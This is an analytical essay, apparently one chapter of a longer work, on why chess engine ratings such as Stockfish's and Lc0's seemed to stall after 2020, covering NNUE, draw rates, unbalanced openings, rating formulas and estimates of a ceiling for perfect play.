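On the Swedish list, the top rating rose more slowly after 2020. In July of that year, Sandin and Haworth listed Stockfish 11 first with 3558. Sandin (2023), in *SSDF Rating List 2023-12-31*, lists Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) first with 3586 and Stockfish 16 second with 3582. The top rating rose by 28 points in three and a half years, or 8 a year. At 50 points a year, it would have reached about 3730 by the end of 2023. Lc0 had stood at 3610 in May but lost 24 points over its next 300 games.

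SSDF still used the same eight-core AMD machine, so its ratings did not benefit from faster processors. One forum member asked the club for a newer model, which he thought would be about four times as fast. But the top rating had risen by 38 points a year from 2001 to 2007, when SSDF also kept the same machine, an Athlon. The stall after 2020 is even stranger because Stockfish made one of its largest gains in the summer of that year.

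### A small network in place of a formula

Until 2020 Stockfish judged positions with a formula whose terms experts wrote by hand and developers tuned with test games. In August 2020 Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced an alternative from programmers of shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network, calculates a single score from basic facts about the position. The developers trained it on millions of positions that an engine had searched to a moderate depth, so it learns to estimate in one step roughly what such a search would find.

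A neural network normally needs far more arithmetic than a formula. A typical move changes only a piece or two, so NNUE avoids most of this arithmetic by keeping the intermediate sums from the previous position and correcting only the parts that the move affects. When the developers switched this shortcut off in a test described in Stockfish's *Useful data*, the engine's speed fell from 1.29 million positions per second to 0.70 million, and it lost 68 Elo points.

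Copeland reports in *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* that even with the shortcut, Stockfish searched only about half as many positions per second as before. The network's more accurate evaluations more than made up for the lost speed. In the first trial, of 60,000 very fast games, the version with the network beat the version with the formula by 93 Elo points. Stockfish 12, released that September, typically won at least ten times as many game pairs against version 11 as it lost. A game pair is two games from the same opening with colours reversed. According to the forum post *SF wiki exploration*, the formula eventually fell about 250 Elo points behind the network, and the developers deleted it in August 2023.

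Tests on a fixed processor don't count the computing used in training. According to their release notes, Stockfish 18 was trained on more than 100 billion positions evaluated by Lc0, and Stockfish 19 on hundreds of billions.

### Nine years of Stockfish on one processor

Computer Chess Index (2026) has tested successive versions of Stockfish on the same Intel i5 processor at 2.7 GHz. It uses three short time limits. Each side has either 8 seconds for the game plus 0.08 seconds per move, 60 seconds plus 0.6 per move, or 144 seconds plus 1.12 per move.

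| Stockfish | Released | 8 s | 60 s | 144 s | Gain from 8 s to 144 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | November 2016 | 3032 | 3279 | 3309 | 277 |
| 9 | February 2018 | 3083 | 3289 | 3397 | 314 |
| 10 | November 2018 | 3129 | 3322 | 3393 | 264 |
| 11 | January 2020 | 3158 | 3383 | 3440 | 282 |
| 12 | September 2020 | 3326 | 3488 | 3530 | 204 |
| 13 | February 2021 | 3363 | 3534 | 3540 | 177 |
| 14 | July 2021 | 3409 | 3556 | 3563 | 154 |
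| 15 | April 2022 | 3461 | 3605 | 3599 | 138 |
| 16 | June 2023 | 3515 | 3607 | 3621 | 106 |
| 17 | September 2024 | 3522 | 3617 | 3638 | 116 |
| 18 | January 2026 | 3553 | 3627 | 3665 | 112 |

Stockfish 12 was rated 168 points above Stockfish 11 in the shortest games and 90 points above it in the longest. Stockfish had previously gained about 40 points a year at both settings. Beyond the normal progress for the seven months between the two versions, the jump was worth 3.7 years of progress in the shortest games, close to the size of the 2008 jump on the Swedish list, but only 1.6 years in the longest. The jump is easy to miss on a graph of many years. Ed Schröder (2021) plotted the top ratings since 2006, and one reader in his thread, *ELO progression by year, period 2006-2021*, found it "very weird" that the jump from NNUE did not show.

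From version 12 to version 18, a span of more than five years, Stockfish gained 227 points in the shortest games and 135 in the longest, or 42 and 25 a year. Most of the gain in the shortest games came early. From version 15 onwards, the rates fell to 24 and 17 a year, so in this table the slowdown began around 2022, well after Stockfish adopted a neural network.

The last column shows that newer versions also gain less from extra thinking time. The longest games give an engine about 17 times as much thinking time as the shortest, which is 4.1 doublings. Stockfish 8 gained 277 points from the extra time, or 68 per doubling, almost exactly the figure SSDF used in 1995. Stockfish 18 gained 112, or 27 per doubling. Thompson's second Belle experiment and the Stockfish 8 slowdown experiment had suggested that an engine gains less as it searches more. Here the gain shrinks from one version to the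 next at the same thinking times.

Stockfish became more than 100 points stronger between versions 8 and 11 without any clear decline in the value of extra time. The gain per doubling began to shrink with version 12 and stopped shrinking at about version 16. The growth of the search tree can't explain this decline, because newer versions skip more of the tree. According to the Stockfish team's FAQ, version 15.1 has an effective branching factor of about 1.5 in deep searches, so doubling the time adds about 1.7 plies. At 27 points per doubling, each extra ply is worth about 16 points, compared with more than 200 for Belle.

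These figures have no error margins, and some must be off by ten points or more, since version 15 appears to play slightly worse with 144 seconds than with 60. The three columns may also have slightly different zeros, which would change the 277 and the 112 by the same amount and leave the 165-point fall between them unchanged.

### How draws squeeze the scale

The Elo formula sees only the score, so frequent draws hold ratings together. Suppose a share q of the games are drawn and the stronger engine wins all the others. Its score is then 1 − q/2, and its lead is

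D = 400 × log10((2 − q) / q)

An engine that never loses leads its opponent by 191 rating points if half the games are drawn, by 70 if 80% are drawn, by 35 if 90% are drawn, and by 3.5 if 99% are drawn. It can increase its lead at a given draw rate only by turning draws into wins, which lowers that rate.

In the thread *Elo points gain from doubling time*, the chess programmer H. G. Muller showed how draws keep a rating lead small. His example was an engine that draws 90% of its games, wins 9.9% and loses 0.1%. It wins 99 games for each one it loses, yet leads by only 34 points. The FAQ has a milder example, in which a convincing match victory with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws amounts to a lead of only 60 points.

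The first trials of NNUE show how draws can shrink an Elo lead. In the 60,000 fast games, the network version won 24,193 and lost 8,543, and 45% were draws. In a second match of 40,000 games, both sides had twice the time and eight processor threads instead of one. Draws rose to 61%, and the network's lead fell from 93 Elo points to 89, even though it won 4.8 games for each loss, up from 2.8. With draws excluded, the Elo formula gives the network a lead of 181 points in the first match and 271 in the second.

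SSDF's games are far longer than any of these. SSDF rates Stockfish 12 at 3547 and Stockfish 11 at 3529, a difference of 18 points with a margin of about 40 either way. Even the top of that range is well below the 90 points in the longest games on the fixed processor. Stockfish 16 beat Stockfish 8, which is almost seven years older, by only 28–12, equivalent to 147 points, compared with 312 in the Index's longest games. Forty games are too few to measure the difference precisely, but a large part of the stall in SSDF's ratings probably comes from long games between engines that seldom lose.

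Some followers of engine chess have tried calculating ratings without draws. In *How many Elo points change for a doubling of uP time?*, Adam Hair played the engine Gaviota against itself, giving one side twice as many nodes. He found that the gain per doubling declined much less at higher levels when he ignored draws. In *what is the rating of engines when you do not count draws?*, Schröder posted a rating list that excluded draws, with Stockfish 13 first at 4098 after 1,157 wins and 46 losses.

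Such ratings can instead exaggerate an engine's lead. An engine with two wins, no losses and 98 draws would be rated infinitely far ahead of its opponent, although two wins are very weak evidence. A small change in the number of losses also moves the rating a lot when losses are rare.

### Openings that force a result

Most testers now reduce draws by choosing the openings. Stefan Pohl compiles openings that give White a clear advantage, close to the border between a draw and a win. Each engine plays both sides of every opening. The better engine should win more often as White and hold the draw more often as Black, so a typical winning score over the two games is 1.5–0.5.

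*VLTC Stockfish testing* (Pohl, 2026) reports 39,000 games between nearly equal engines that had half an hour each. White won 14,243, Black won 41, and the other 63% were draws. According to the FAQ, the draw rate between top engines approaches 100% from balanced openings.

The finals of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), a long-running tournament on powerful computers, show the same change. In the table of finals that Chessdom, a chess news site, published in 2026, Stockfish and Lc0 drew 81 of their 100 games in the season that ended in February 2019. In early 2026, when Stockfish beat a newer engine, Reckless, by 59–41, only 36 of the 100 games were draws. The engines became much stronger between these two finals, which by itself should have produced more draws. The most likely reason for the fall is the choice of openings. My TCEC Experience's *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025)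 notes that a human expert, Jeroen Noomen, chose the openings for the Season 27 final and that the engines had almost no freedom to vary them.

The choice of openings has a large effect on the measured Elo difference. The Stockfish developers played version 17 against version 14 in games of 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move, and version 17 led by 72 Elo points from balanced openings and 164 from unbalanced ones. From the balanced openings, version 17 won 13,475 game pairs, lost 131 and tied 22,234.

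Unbalanced openings also limit the rating lead an engine can show. If Black can never win, the best possible result from a pair of games is a win with White and a draw with Black. That is 75% of the points, or a lead of 191 Elo. Version 17 is already close to this limit with a lead of 164 Elo, and it won 81% of its game pairs by the best possible score of 1.5–0.5.

Ratings also depend on the formula used to calculate them. Ordo, which Pohl uses, applies the ordinary Elo formula to the scores. BayesElo, which CCRL and the Index use, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss with an allowance for draws. Larry Kaufman argued in Schröder's thread in 2021 that BayesElo pulls ratings closer together as draws increase. He put the earlier contraction at perhaps 10% and wondered whether it now hid up to half of a new version's gain. He wrote that continued use of BayesElo would make progress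 appear to falter.

As a rough check, the Index shows a gain of 61 points between versions 14 and 17 in its 60-second games. The developers' own match, with the same time limit but different balanced openings, gave 72 by the ordinary formula. If BayesElo accounts for the whole difference, it contracts the gain by about 15%. At the shortest time limits, however, the corresponding figures are 113 and 108, which show no contraction. The openings seem to matter much more than the formula.

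Stockfish's release notes give the highest estimates, with gains of up to 46 points for version 17 over 16, 46 for 18 over 17 and 44 for 19 over 18. These are the best results from matches between related engines, and the Index shows only 7 to 17 points for version 17 and 10 to 31 for version 18. Kaufman had also tested engines of many strengths against Lc0, which searches and evaluates differently, and found that the differences between them were about two-thirds of what the rating lists showed. He concluded that the progress was real but overstated, so the usual tests can err in both directions.

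### Has the engine slowed, or the measure?

The matches between versions 14 and 17 can separate the effect of draws from a real decline in the value of thinking time. The developers gave version 14 up to eight times as much time as its opponent and recorded how quickly it caught up. They also calculated a second measure, which ignores tied pairs:

game-pair score = 100 × log10((2a + b) / (2c + d))

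Here a is the number of pairs that an engine won 2–0 and b is the number it won 1.5–0.5, while c and d are the numbers of corresponding losses. The table shows the average gain per doubling of version 14's time, calculated from each equal-time match and the match in which version 14 had eight times as much time.

| Measure | From 10 to 80 seconds | From 60 to 480 seconds | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
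| Elo, balanced openings | 41 | 21 | 48% |
| Elo, unbalanced openings | 61 | 39 | 36% |
| Game-pair score, balanced openings | 64 | 52 | 19% |
| Game-pair score, unbalanced openings | 67 | 57 | 15% |

In ordinary Elo from balanced openings, the value of a doubling seems to halve as games get longer. The game-pair score falls by less than a fifth and hardly depends on the openings. So more than half of the apparent decline comes from draws. The rest looks real, since it remains when ties are removed.

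In another set of matches, the developers gave each version from 7 to 15 an extra 20% of thinking time in 5-second games. From unbalanced openings, the extra time was worth about 38 to 40 points to versions 7 to 11, still 37.5 to version 12, and 24.5 to version 15. Two sets of more balanced openings gave similar falls. The error margins are 4 to 7 points, too small to account for the change. Like the Index, these matches show that extra time kept its value until the network was introduced and then lost some of it. This is plausibly because a good network's evaluation already captures much of what the engine could find with the old formula only by searching further.

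Endgame tables, which give perfect play for positions with up to six pieces, also help newer versions of Stockfish less. They added 14 to 17 points to versions 6 to 11, 7 to version 12 and less than 3 to version 15. The newer versions evidently play these endings almost as well without the tables, which is progress towards perfect play in one part of the game.

Software kept improving during this period. This can be measured without rating scales by finding how much extra time an old version needs to match a new one. Version 14 needed about six times as much time as version 17 in games of 10 seconds, and about 16 times as much in games of 60 seconds. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the developers tested only up to eight times as much time, and version 14 was still slightly behind at that point. A factor of 16 is four doublings in a little over three years, compared with the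 five doublings Hippke found in the eight years between versions 3 and 13.

That comparison makes the recent versions look better than they are, because the old engine needs more extra time to close a given gap if extra time now adds less strength. By the game-pair scores, about half of the increase from six times to 16 comes from a larger lead and half from the smaller benefit of extra time. Even the factor of six is 2.6 doublings, a slightly faster pace than Hippke's.

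Ratings from long games with unbalanced openings show smaller gains. Pohl's list has Stockfish 16 at 3811, 17 at 3846, 18 at 3875 and 19 at 3905. That is a gain of 94 points in a little over three years, or 29 a year, compared with the 37 or 38 a year that software used to add on fixed hardware. The gains in the release notes for the same three upgrades add up to at most 136 points, or 43 a year, while the note for version 14 gave 80 a year for the previous five years. Some slowdown was to be expected, because those five years included the introduction of the neural network. The slowdown did not continue with the latest upgrade, from version 18 to 19, which added 30 points in only seven months.

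Extra computing improves play less than it did before 2020, and software gains in long games look somewhat smaller, but the near-halt in ratings on the Swedish list greatly exaggerates both changes.

### One engine, many ratings

The best engine's rating now depends heavily on the list. Stockfish 18 is rated 3665 in the Index's longest games, 3875 on Pohl's list, and 4093 on Banks's list for games from shuffled starting positions, where Reckless is first with 4101. Stockfish's three ratings span more than 400 points, or about eight years of progress at the old rate.

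Ratings differ between lists partly because the lists anchor their scales to different engines. Pohl ties his list to Stockfish 19, while Chess Engines Diary (2025), a hobby list, fixes an old engine, Critter 1.6a, at 3230. On that scale, the list's top entry, a Stockfish build from December 2024, is rated 3760.

The rest comes from conditions that stretch or compress rating differences. Chessdom's *New record* reports that Stockfish reached 3707 on TCEC's list in April 2025, with Lc0 at 3670. That list uses Stockfish 13 as its benchmark, at 3522. In the Index's longest games, version 13 has a similar rating of 3540, but version 17.1 has only 3646. Four years of progress therefore added 185 points on TCEC's list and 106 on the Index's. TCEC's ratings also include the effect of new hardware, which Chessdom described in 2025 as far above any other public setup.

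| List | Top entry | Rating | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSDF, December 2023 | Lc0 0.29.0 | 3586 | Two hours for 40 moves, engines' own opening libraries |
| Computer Chess Index, March 2026 | Stockfish 18 | 3665 | One slow processor, balanced openings, BayesElo |
| TCEC, April 2025 | Stockfish | 3707 | Powerful computers, imposed openings |
| Chess Engines Diary, August 2025 | Stockfish, December 2024 build | 3760 | 3 minutes plus 3 seconds per move, Ordo |
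| CCRL blitz, May 2026 | Stockfish 17.1 on eight processors | 3792 | 2 minutes plus 1 second per move, BayesElo |
| Pohl, November 2026 | Stockfish, November 2026 build | 3920 | Half-hour games, unbalanced openings, Ordo |

Anyone who joined up entries from this table would find a rise of 334 points in under three years, which no engine made.

### A rating for perfect play

In *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* (August 2026), Frederic Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, argued that no player or program would ever exceed a rating of about 4000. He reasoned that chess "is essentially a draw", so an engine that calculates deeply enough can steer any game to at least a draw. By his reasoning, two such engines can't beat each other, and more computing no longer helps. This argument supports the existence of a ceiling but doesn't establish that it is 4000, which is Friedel's own estimate. The curve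 in his article levels off there because he asked ChatGPT to draw one that did.

Other estimates of the rating limit are based on draws. A reader of Friedel's article wrote that around 2010 he had extrapolated the rising share of draws in computer games to a limit of about 3800, which he now thinks is slightly too high. In fastgm's 2016 thread on the Komodo tests, Laskos guessed that at 3700 to 3800 on CCRL's scale a doubling would add nothing and Komodo would draw every game against itself. In 2013 he had used Houdini's results and a different formula to calculate a limit of about 4870, more than a thousand points higher.

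An engine that draws every game against itself could still play imperfectly, because both copies could make the same mistakes and fail to punish them. Laskos allowed for this, and expected an engine at that level to almost never lose from the normal starting position.

Correspondence chess, in which players may use engines and take days over a move, is perhaps the best evidence that the limit is near. The world championship that began in 2022 had 126 draws and no decisive games, according to a forum post titled *ELO rating*. If the best engines often made mistakes even with days to think, some of these games should have had a winner, unless the opponents' engines missed the same chances.

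Years before Friedel's article, some rating lists already had Stockfish 15.1 above 4000, according to the FAQ. Friedel meant the conventional human scale, so those ratings don't refute him, but nobody can test his number on that scale because the gap between Stockfish and humans is now too large to measure.

The rating ceiling also depends on the openings. If a perfect player met today's best engine from balanced openings, won one game in ten and drew the rest, it would be rated 35 points higher. From openings on the border between a draw and a win for White, it might win every game as White and draw every game as Black, which would put it 191 points ahead.
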